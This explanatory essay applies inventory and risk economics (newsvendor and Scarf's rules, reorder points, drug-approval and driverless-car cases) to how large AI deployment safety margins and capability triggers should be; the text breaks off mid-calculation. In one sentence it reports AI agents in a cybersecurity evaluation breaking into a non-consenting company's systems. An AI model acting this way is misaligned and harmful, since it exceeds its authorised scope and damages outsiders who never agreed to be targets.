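# How Large Safety Margins in AI Deployment Should Be

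## What a safety margin is and when it becomes waste

A safety margin in AI deployment is the distance a developer deliberately keeps between what it does and the point at which it expects serious harm. Developers keep such margins when they prepare protections early, allow extra time for tests, release a model to a few people before everyone else, or block requests that are probably harmless. Each of these precautions has a downside. Deciding how large they should be is much like a shopkeeper deciding how much spare stock to hold when sales are unpredictable.

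Suppose a shop sells about 100 bags of flour a week and takes one delivery, on Monday. In roughly two weeks out of three, sales land within 20 bags of that average, and in the remaining weeks they stray further. An owner who stocks exactly 100 bags will run out in about half of all weeks. So the owner stocks more, and the extra bags are a buffer: spare stock, time or capacity that someone holds because nobody can predict demand, durations or growth exactly. If sales follow the usual bell curve, the buffer works out like this:

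| Spare bags | Weeks in which the shop has enough | Gain from each bag added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 26 | 90% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 33 | 95% | 0.7 |
| 47 | 99% | 0.3 |
| 62 | 99.9% | 0.06 |

More bags of flour always protect against more outcomes, but each added bag protects less than the one before, and no finite number covers every week. The study guide Fiveable describes the same diminishing return for stock in general: going from 95 to 99 percent coverage takes nearly twice as much extra stock as going from 90 to 95 percent.

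Meanwhile every bag costs about the same to keep. It ties up cash, takes up shelf space and may spoil. Say that comes to $1 a week, and that each bag the shop cannot supply costs it $20 in lost custom. A spare bag then earns its place if customers call for it more often than one week in twenty. The thirty-third bag just about passes; the thirty-fourth fails, and so does every bag after it. Those further bags are waste, meaning the part of a margin whose added protection is worth less than its added cost. (Inventory theorists express the balance as a critical ratio, the cost of too little margin divided by the sum of the costs of too little and too much.)

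A margin can therefore go unused without being wasteful. In half of all weeks the 33 spare bags are still on the shelf on Sunday night, but the owner was right to buy them because nobody knew on Monday which kind of week it would be. Likewise, a shop with 62 spare bags has 29 too many, even after the freak week that uses them all.

A safety margin can also be cut too far. In an interview, *Factory Physics Explained* (Graban, 2007), Mark Spearman, who co-wrote the operations textbook *Factory Physics*, described a manufacturer that had reduced its stock of half-finished goods until machines stood idle for lack of parts. When Spearman's firm put a small buffer back between the machines, output rose by over 20 percent. This is a consultant's account of his own success, but it is well understood that a missing buffer also costs money, which shows up elsewhere in the accounts.

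### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text and other data, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. During and after training, staff and outside specialists run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer judges that a model needs stronger protections. The developer then adds safeguards, measures to prevent misuse or other harm. It trains some into the model, such as refusing harmful requests, and builds others around it, such as a classifier, an automated filter that allows or blocks requests. Employees usually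 get the model before the public does.

Most large developers have put a version of this in writing. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

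The steps overlap. OpenAI has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical, and it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Dangerous behaviour can begin inside the company, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research in sealed test environments, use by employees and public release.

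### Where the margin sits

A developer can leave a safety margin at four points along this path, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved all four.

One kind of margin is a trigger level, a level of ability below the capability threshold at which the developer starts preparing. The gap between the two is valuable because of the time a model takes to cross it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that protections against biological, chemical and cyber risks may need significant resources and lead time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* expressed this margin as a distance, allowing the company to release a model under ordinary protections if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI applied a similar idea to its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's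 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls at once and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It did not announce until 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

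A safety margin can also be time, with days or weeks scheduled for testing beyond what the tests should need. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum testing period, during which employees could use a new model only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to ninety.

Such a reserve is time set aside in advance, which makes it different from a delay. In November 2026 Anthropic put off a release by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for the new model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In September OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry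 faces new safety*). Both companies deserve credit for keeping their distance from harm, but both delays look like the result of plans with too little spare time. Anthropic's other step, a trial of a two-week wait before a frontier model helps to train its successors, is a true reserve.

A staged rollout can also provide a safety margin. The developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access later, which limits exposure because people who do not have the model yet cannot misuse it or suffer from its faults. For example, OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

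The remaining margin is in how strict the safeguards are. A classifier cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a cautious developer sets it to block some requests that are probably fine. The harmless requests it blocks are false positives. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and that the checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It set even stricter thresholds for accounts it judged to be higher risk, which kept the largest margin for where the danger was greater.

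### Stock, time and capacity

Operations researchers sort buffers into three kinds: stock, which is finished work waiting for demand; time, which is the delay a customer will accept; and capacity, which is the ability to do more work than average demand requires. *Inventory-Time Buffers vs. Capacity Buffers Tradeoff in Project Production Systems* (2026), by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and the Project Production Institute, states the underlying law that some mixture of the three will always absorb the variability in a system. A manager can choose the mixture. If nobody does, the variability tends to show up as piles of unfinished work and late delivery, as when a launch slips because a classifier is not ready.

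One kind of buffer can replace another. In the interview with Graban, Spearman gives Dell and Toyota as examples. Dell built computers to order, so it held no finished machines, and its customers wanted their computers quickly, so it couldn't use time as a buffer either. Instead, it kept enough factory capacity for peak demand and left some of it idle the rest of the year. Toyota cut its stock of parts and made up for it with spare capacity, running two twelve-hour shifts a day but scheduling only ten hours of work in each.

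An AI developer has the same choice. Suppose testing a model usually takes four weeks, but six when the testers find a serious weakness. The developer can keep a buffer of time by promising a release in six weeks, and it will usually be ready early. It can keep extra testers and computing power, most of which it will hardly need in an ordinary month, and use them to bring the six-week case closer to four. Or it can keep stock by building and testing a stronger classifier before any model needs one, so that it can switch the classifier on after a bad result instead of starting to design one.

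Extra testers can't fully replace a longer wait, because they do little to reveal faults that appear only after a model has run for a long time or built up a memory of past work. This is a reason to lengthen the wait as models improve, since annawang expects such faults to become more common.

The three kinds also differ in how long they last and how easily people overlook what they give up for them. Unused capacity can't be saved for later, so a tester's idle week is gone for good. A classifier can be kept, though it becomes less useful as attackers learn to get around it. People most often undercount time. The Berkeley team suggests that builders favour buffers of stock and time because poor accounting makes them seem free, while capacity needs money up front. Delaying a model likewise produces no invoice, but its users go without it for those weeks and its developer falls behind competitors.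 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

### Where the comparison with inventory is weak

A shop that runs out of flour on Friday can restock on Monday. Good and bad weeks average out over a year, and the owner's one-in-twenty rule depends on that averaging. Some mistakes in AI deployment can also be corrected quickly. A developer can loosen an overly strict filter the next morning, and it can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But it cannot recall a stolen copy, or a pathogen that someone has made with a model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses such losses, including sabotage by AI systems that would "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. When a loss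 can't be undone, the average over many repetitions is a poor guide, and a developer has reason to want more protection than the shop's rule would recommend.

The shop also has last year's sales figures. Aviation regulators likewise have data and understand how aircraft fail, so they can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Frontier AI, by contrast, has little track record and may fail in ways nobody has seen, as the Frontier Model Forum observes. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

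This matters more when the feared event is rare. Suppose the owner in the flour example has misjudged how much sales vary, and the typical swing is 30 bags instead of 20. With 33 spare bags, the shop now runs out in about 14 percent of weeks instead of 5, which is bad but survivable. With 62, it runs out in about one week in fifty instead of the expected one in a thousand. The same modest error makes the first estimate wrong by a factor of nearly three and the second by a factor of nearly twenty. The harms that AI developers most want to avoid are rare, like the shortage in the second case.

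Engineers have long built bridges stronger than the heaviest expected load requires. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* explains that they keep such reserves because conditions vary and because their knowledge may be wrong. They can calculate only for familiar kinds of variation. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore argued in *Safe Design* that safety cannot just mean the lowest calculated risk. Doorn and Hansson conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that margins and risk calculations complement each other, and that the calculations are most useful for setting priorities and judging what a given measure achieves. Part of an AI safety margin likewise has to cover ignorance, and the size of that part can't be worked out from sales records. But ignorance can be used to excuse a margin of any size, so whoever sets one should at least name the unknown it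 covers and the finding that would allow it to shrink.

The last weakness is that the shopkeeper bears the loss from unsold flour and most of the loss from an empty shelf. A developer bears much of the loss from a delay, but the harm from a margin that is too thin may fall on people who had no part in the decision. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to be a target. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose thinner margins than the public would want. Thick margins can also harm outsiders, such as a security team whose legitimate work is blocked by a filter, or everyone, if users move to a less careful supplier. Anthropic says it wants the benefits of its models to exceed the downsides for the world at large. That is the right comparison to make,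 but it is much harder than the shopkeeper's.

Bank capital is a better comparison than the flour shop when a failure could harm outsiders. Regulators make banks hold capital partly because one bank's failure can bring down others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes "AI safety buffers" on the same principle, with larger buffers for models that took more computing power to train, act with more autonomy and reach further into other systems. A coordinator would rescore a deployment whenever its reach changed, and even a highly capable model in a sealed environment would never score zero. The score reflects how far harm could spread but not how likely it is, so a developer that adopts it still has to weigh the protection against its drawbacks.

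## Pricing early release against late release

In one of the earliest calculations of a buffer, the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out in 1888 how much cash a bank should hold to cover unpredictable withdrawals. Inventory theorists later studied the same problem for a newspaper seller, who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one, and called it the newsvendor problem. A developer can use the solution to weigh the risk of releasing a model too early against the risk of releasing it too late, as long as it can quantify the loss from each.

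### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must set a release date. Its staff need time to find and repair the model's serious weaknesses, but they can't tell when they have found the last one. Releasing too early gives the public a flawed model, while releasing too late leaves a sound model unused in the meantime.

Call the cost of each missing week U and the cost of each surplus week O, and let F be the probability that the time allowed is enough. Now add a little more time. With probability 1 − F the repairs need it, and the addition saves U per week. With probability F they don't, and the addition wastes O per week. More time is worth adding as long as

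U × (1 − F) > O × F

Each addition raises F, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The developer should stop when they are equal, which happens when

F = U / (U + O)

The fraction on the right is called the critical ratio, and the rule is to add margin until the probability that it is enough equals this ratio. In the flour shop, each missing bag costs $19, after subtracting the $1 the shop saves by not keeping it, and each surplus bag costs $1. The ratio is therefore 19/20, or 95 percent, which is why the shop keeps 33 spare bags.

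For the developer, suppose a week of delay costs $10 million and a week with a flawed model in public use costs $990 million. Too little margin then costs 99 times as much as too much, and the critical ratio is 99 percent. Suppose also that the repairs take four weeks on average and follow the bell curve, or normal distribution, with a standard deviation of one week. (The standard deviation measures the typical swing around the average; in the flour shop it was 20 bags.) The balance shifts like this as the developer adds time:

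| Weeks beyond the average | Chance that the repairs need longer | Expected saving from more time, per week added | Expected waste, per week added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $495 million | $5 million |
| 1 | 16% | $157 million | $8.4 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | $22.5 million | $9.8 million |
| 2.3 | 1% | $9.9 million | $9.9 million |
| 3 | 0.13% | $1.3 million | $10 million |

The developer should release after 6.3 weeks, even though the model will usually be ready sooner.

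The prices don't have to be exact. If the developer estimates the harm at twice or half its true value, the best release date moves by less than two days. This helps because nobody can estimate the harm from a flawed model to within a few percent. However, the result is much more sensitive to the assumption that repair times follow a bell curve.

### Why the tail decides the answer

In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much a seller should stock if he knows only the average and standard deviation of demand. Scarf's rule picks the quantity with the lowest expected cost in the worst case, across all distributions with that average and standard deviation. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) gives the formula. If each unit of shortage costs r times as much as each unit of excess, the formula simplifies to a margin of (r − 1) / (2√r)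 standard deviations above average demand.

| Cost of too little, relative to too much | Critical ratio | Margin under a normal distribution | Margin under Scarf's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 1.6 standard deviations | 2.1 |
| 99 | 99% | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 3.1 | 15.8 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 3.7 | 50 |

The two columns are close at 19 to 1, and Scarf noticed that the two methods nearly agree for critical ratios between 5 and 95 percent. But at 9,999 to 1, the developer with a four-week repair job would release after 7.7 weeks by one method and after 54 weeks by the other.

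The bell curve gives the small answer because its tail, the part far from the average, thins out very fast. Moving from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations cuts the chance of a shortfall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

A standard deviation alone does not limit how long repairs can take. Suppose they take almost exactly four weeks in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and 104 weeks in the remaining case. The standard deviation is still one week, because a deviation of 100 weeks, squared and multiplied by a probability of 1 in 10,000, comes to 1. If the bad case had a probability of 1 in 100, it could lie only about ten weeks from the mean, so an event a hundred times rarer can be ten times further away with the same standard deviation. Scarf's rule places the margin about halfway to that event, because a longer or shorter wait would expose the developer to another distribution with a higher expected cost.

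Critics call this too conservative. Das and colleagues quote one group who object that the worst case is often unrealistic and that planning for it leads to poor results in likelier cases. Das and colleagues reply that the quantity matters more than the odd distribution used to derive it. Scarf's quantity is also exactly right for a smooth distribution with a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls only with the square of its distance from the average. When they mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into ordinary demand, Scarf's quantity did better at high critical ratios than the quantity designed for ordinary demand alone.

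Their generalised version of the rule allows for thinner tails. If the chance of a long overrun falls with the fourth power of its length, a hundredfold rise in the cost ratio roughly triples the margin, whereas under Scarf's rule it increases the margin tenfold. A developer with grounds for assuming a thinner tail can therefore justify a much shorter wait.

For catastrophic risks, the size of the margin therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail. At a cost ratio of 99, a developer may be choosing between adding two weeks and adding five. At 9,999, the choice is between four weeks and almost a year, and finding out which is right would take records of many thousands of similar releases, which nobody has. The claim that a margin of 3.7 standard deviations gives 99.99 percent coverage thus rests almost entirely on the assumption of a bell curve.

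The developer shouldn't necessarily wait a year, because waiting is an expensive defence against a rare disaster and reducing the possible loss is often cheaper. Suppose the developer can cut the damage from a flawed release to a hundredth, for example by keeping the ability to withdraw the model or by limiting who can use its riskiest abilities. The cost ratio falls from 9,999 to about 100, and the margin under Scarf's rule falls from 50 standard deviations to 5. Under a bell curve, the same measure would shorten the wait by less than a week and a half, so a developer that relies on the bell curve will undervalue the measure.

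The newsvendor rule also assumes that each missing week adds the same harm, but a catastrophe may do as much harm after a shortfall of one day as after ten weeks. The developer should then estimate how much another week of work reduces the chance of the catastrophe. If the week costs $10 million and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the week is worthwhile when it lowers that chance by more than 1 in 10,000. When further work has almost no effect on the risk, the developer should stop that work, even if the remaining risk is large. It then needs a different safeguard, or it should not release the model.

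### What a week of delay costs

People usually estimate the harm side of the calculation with some care and leave the delay side blank. Three costs belong there.

| Cost of delay | Who bears it | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone benefits | Mostly users and the people they serve | Improvement over the best model already available, per user per week, multiplied by the number of users |
| Defenders left without tools | Organisations that attackers target, and their customers | Serious flaws the model would find each week, multiplied by the share that attackers would exploit first and the average loss |
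| Lost revenue for safety work | The developer, and the public if the research suffers | Lost revenue minus the cost of serving users, multiplied by the share that would have paid for extra safety research |

Delaying a release deprives users only of the new model's improvement over the best one already available, which they can keep using while they wait. A developer can measure that improvement by giving some testers the new model and others the old one, then comparing what they get done. It should also expect use to grow after launch. If the model's retirement date is fixed, a week's delay removes a week of use at the level reached just before retirement, which may be far above the level at launch.

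Delaying a release can leave defenders better off, since attackers go without the model too. If defenders get access early, as in OpenAI's plan for Astra, delaying the general release harms them much less.

The argument that revenue from a release funds safety work is the easiest to abuse, because a developer could use it to defend any release. One check is whether the safety budget shrank after an earlier delay. If it didn't, the delay took no money from safety work.

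Late release has two further drawbacks that need their own methods of estimation: users can move to a less careful supplier (displacement), and the developer can lose its lead over rivals.

A delay can cost a developer and society quite different amounts. When a customer spends $100 with a rival during the delay, the developer loses $100, but society loses only the difference in value between the two products. But a hospital may use a model to save time worth far more than it pays for the model, and the developer's revenue doesn't include that extra value.

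Suppose the $990 million of weekly harm stays the same, but only $90 million of it falls on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. A week of delay costs the developer $10 million and costs everyone together $30 million. The developer's critical ratio is 90 percent, so it adds 1.3 weeks under a bell curve. Society's ratio is 97 percent, which calls for 1.9 weeks, so the developer releases too early, as people usually worry private incentives will lead it to do. But if delay cost everyone $110 million a week, the two ratios would be equal, and above that figure a selfish developer would wait too long.

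### Pricing both errors in drug approval

Drug regulators can make the same two errors, approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. The conventional trial standard limits the chance of the first error to 2.5 percent, regardless of the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold the US Food and Drug Administration should use to minimise the expected harm from both errors. The result was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the standard, and a stricter 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

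In the working paper behind this study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo scored the harm of each error per patient on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. They scored approving an ineffective drug at 0.07, the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. They treated rejecting an effective drug as equal in harm to the disease itself, which they measured by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people affected.

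| Disease | Severity | Best threshold for approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, and for prostate cancer it does less harm.

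They also count the harm from delay, since a trial with more patients takes longer. Adding one patient to each arm of the trial does harm equal to 0.004 percent of the loss from rejecting an effective drug. The harm from delay therefore equals about 4 percent of that loss in the pancreatic cancer trial and about 10 percent in the prostate cancer trial. This is why the best trial for pancreatic cancer, the deadlier disease, is also the shorter one.

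Montazerhodjat and Lo's thresholds depend heavily on their assumption that a new drug has an even chance of working. When they raise that chance to 60 percent, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. They also use the same side-effect figure for every drug. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little trust, but the ranking of diseases is more robust, and a single standard for both pancreatic and prostate cancer is hard to defend.

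An AI developer that applies one level of caution to every ability of a model probably makes the same mistake, leaving too much margin for some abilities and too little for others. It has no equivalent of the national disease statistics that made the drug calculation possible, but it can use another of Montazerhodjat and Lo's methods and work backwards from a standard to the harms that would justify it. They found that a typical trial at the 2.5 percent standard would suit a mild disease, with a severity of about 0.02, that affects about 17,500 people. Similarly, a release margin of two standard deviations under a bell curve implies that too little margin is about 43 times as harmful as too much. If a developer finds that ratio absurd, it should change its margin.

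### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the think tank RAND, modelled how keeping driverless cars off the road until they were nearly perfect would affect road deaths. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives.

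Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. Over the first 15 years the result held in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Two assumptions drive this. Cars improve faster when they drive more, and each crash does limited damage, so a bad year can't wipe out the gains of later years. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.)

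Kalra said the right answer was probably somewhere between selling cars as soon as they beat the average driver and holding them back for much longer. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all.

Events have followed neither scenario. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020 on the terms that RAND imagined. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, expanded in steps, from trials on closed courses to phased testing on public roads. In a peer-reviewed 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, or about 3 where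 human drivers would have had about 58.

These are the company's own figures, though it publishes the underlying data and uses peer-reviewed methods. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities have hardly any snow. The distance driven is also too short to compare deaths, which RAND modelled, because human drivers at the national rate would have been involved in only about three fatal accidents over it. But the gap in serious injuries is far too large to be chance. A fleet of a few thousand taxis seems to have come close to RAND's "nearly perfect" on city streets years before 2035. This suggests that cars needed less widespread use to improve than RAND assumed, which weakens the case for selling them when they are barely better than human drivers.

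Waymo's record also makes it possible to estimate the harm from delaying release, which few AI developers can do as concretely. When its cars were driving just over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Keeping such a fleet off city streets for a week would therefore have led to roughly one more serious-injury crash, if its passengers had travelled in ordinary cars instead.

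In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The fix was not enough, and three of its cars later entered a construction closure on Highway 101. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It also restricted its freeway driving in other states. At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

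This was a mild form of the backlash that Kalra feared, and it happened without a crash. The ban covered only the kind of road where the cars had gone wrong, so Waymo could keep operating elsewhere. We can't tell from Waymo's safety figures whether the ban was too cautious, because they have no human benchmark for freeways. Similarly, an AI system's good average record is weak evidence of how it will do in a new setting, and a developer is better off with a release it can restrict one setting at a time than with one it must either keep or withdraw entirely.

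### When waiting brings information

RAND's cars improve because people use them. When a developer instead learns by waiting and can't undo a release, the argument for delay is much stronger. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman made this case in 2023. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, sets out their argument and replies with a two-period model.

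Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 1 a year for two years, but has a 20 percent chance of also doing damage worth 4 a year. Its expected value is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 a year, so a society that adopts it at once and can never give it up expects to gain 0.4 over the two years.

Suppose instead that society waits a year while laboratories study the system, and that they are certain to discover any damage. Society gets nothing in the first year. In the second, there is an 80 percent chance that the system is harmless and brings 1, so waiting is worth 0.8, twice as much as adopting at once. Waiting is still better with imperfect studies if they have more than a one in three chance of catching a harmful system.

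The result holds only if adoption is permanent. If society could drop the system after a year, it would adopt it at once, gain the expected 0.2, and still act on the laboratories' findings.

Gans's objection is that some harms never appear in a laboratory. A study can show what a chatbot does to one pupil's essay, but not how schools, teachers and pupils will adapt to each other once everyone has one. In his model, harm comes to light only through use, and the chance of noticing it equals the share of society that has adopted the system. With the same benefits and damage, the best level of adoption in the first year works out as follows:

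| Chance that the system is harmful | If nobody can learn anything | If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible | If use reveals harm and adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | About two thirds |
| 27% | None | Full | About 45% |
| 45% | None | None | None |

In the middle row, the system has a 27 percent chance of being harmful and loses 0.08 on average in its first year, so a society that could learn nothing would refuse it. But a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and if it isn't, society gains 1 in the second year. Surprisingly, this information makes the small expected loss worth accepting. Even when adoption is permanent, a partial trial is worth the risk. In the top row, permanence instead makes an optimistic society hold back.

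Gans and the advocates of delay disagree mainly about where the information comes from. Gans's model is weakest for the most severe harms, because it assumes that the benefits of later years can make up for any damage in the first. He writes mostly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. If the first sign of trouble is a pandemic, learning from it comes too late to prevent the damage. The model also counts a year without visible harm as evidence of safety, which is unsafe for harms that take several years to appear.

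A release can also seem reversible when it is not. Waymo can update every car it owns, and in December 2025 it recalled its software to stop its taxis from passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A developer that counts on correcting its mistakes after release should know how long a fix takes and how it will find out if the fix fails.

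A developer can apply both arguments to a single model by considering each of its doubts about the model separately. Specialists can test in a laboratory whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen, and the harm from a mistake could be permanent, so that doubt justifies waiting. The developer will learn how often a new filter interrupts a hospital's ordinary work mainly from hospitals, so delaying release for another month would teach it almost nothing about that, and it can loosen the filter the day after a problem appears.

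## Setting capability triggers early enough to prepare

Some releases are late only because a protection isn't ready, as when the unfinished classifiers delayed Anthropic's model by six weeks. A developer can avoid such delays by starting work on the protection sooner, but it has to decide when to start while its models are still improving.

### When the shop should reorder

Suppose the flour shop switches to a supplier who accepts orders on any day but needs four weeks to deliver. The shop sells 100 bags a week on average, so it expects to sell 400 while it waits. If the owner orders when the shop has exactly 400 bags left, it will run out before the delivery about half the time. The owner should order sooner, at a level that inventory theorists call the reorder point:

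reorder point = expected use during the lead time + safety stock

The safety stock covers unusually high sales during the four weeks. It is smaller than four separate one-week buffers, because good and bad weeks partly cancel out. If each week's sales are independent of the last, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the time. One week's standard deviation is 20 bags, so four weeks' is 20 × √4 = 40. Covering 95 percent of cases takes 1.645 standard deviations, or 66 bags, so the owner should order when stock falls to 466.

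That works if the owner always knows how much flour is left. An owner who counts the bags only every two weeks may notice the low stock two weeks late, so the reorder point has to cover six weeks instead of four. It rises to 600 bags plus a safety stock of 81.

### From bags of flour to doublings of ability

For a developer, what runs down is the distance between what its models can do and the capability threshold. The decision to build a protection takes the place of the order, and the trigger level is the reorder point. AI ability has tended to grow by a steady percentage, so it is easiest to measure the distance in doublings. Preparation should start this many doublings before the threshold:

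distance = (C + L) / D + z × s × √(C + L) + A

C is the time between checks and L is the lead time, both in months. D is how many months ability takes to double, so (C + L) / D is the growth to expect, in doublings, before the protection is ready. The square-root term is the safety stock, where s is the typical forecast error after one month, in doublings, and z is the number of standard deviations to cover. A is an allowance for tests that underestimate a model's ability.

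The best-known measure of doubling is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to complete it and recording how long they take. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

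Suppose a developer checks its models every month and needs three months to build a protection, for a total of four months. Suppose also that the forecast error is 0.3 doublings per square-root month, the developer wants 95 percent cover, and its tests are accurate, so A is zero.

| | Ability doubles every 3.6 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth in four months | 1.11 doublings | 0.57 |
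| Safety stock | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Distance from trigger to threshold | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| Trigger level, as a share of the threshold | 1/4.3 | 1/2.9 |
| Expected time from trigger to threshold | 7.6 months | 10.9 months |

A developer that set its threshold at a 40-hour time horizon would start preparing when the horizon reached a little over 9 hours on the faster trend, or just under 14 hours on the slower one.

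In the last row, slower progress leads to an earlier start on the calendar because the safety stock is the same number of doublings in both columns, and each doubling takes longer on the slower trend. With this margin, the protection in an average case sits idle for about three and a half months before the model needs it on the faster trend, and for almost seven months on the slower one. Moving from 95 to 99 percent cover adds another 0.4 doublings, or six more idle weeks at the current pace. The critical ratio shows whether the extra cover is worth the extra idle time.

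Lead times are uncertain too. If the work can easily overrun by six weeks, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, models gain another 0.4 doublings before it is finished. If we treat six weeks as the standard deviation of the lead time and combine it with the forecast error by adding the squares, the trigger moves from 1/4.3 of the threshold to 1/5. A developer that has built a similar protection before can estimate overruns from its own record, probably more reliably than it can forecast AI progress.

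### When the trend itself is uncertain

The square root in the formula depends on monthly surprises being independent. If they are, a fast month doesn't change the chance that the next one will be fast, and the errors partly cancel. But if the developer has the doubling time wrong, that mistake adds an error in the same direction every month, and these errors don't cancel.

The doubling time has already fallen once, from 7 months to 3.6, and progress may be speeding up inside AI companies as well. In a study of Anthropic's internal progress, METR found that scores on one benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR estimated that capabilities overall were improving roughly twice as fast, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is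 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

If the 3.6-month figure is uncertain to the same degree, the true doubling time could be anywhere from 2.4 to 5.5 months. Forecasts based on the two ends of that range differ by 0.9 doublings after four months and 2.8 after twelve. Ordinary monthly surprises add up to a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings after four months and only 1.04 after twelve.

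To include both, replace s × √t in the formula with √(s²t + r²t²), where t is the total time and r is the standard deviation of the monthly growth rate. An interval as wide as METR's makes r about 0.07 doublings a month. With ability doubling every 3.6 months, the trigger levels are:

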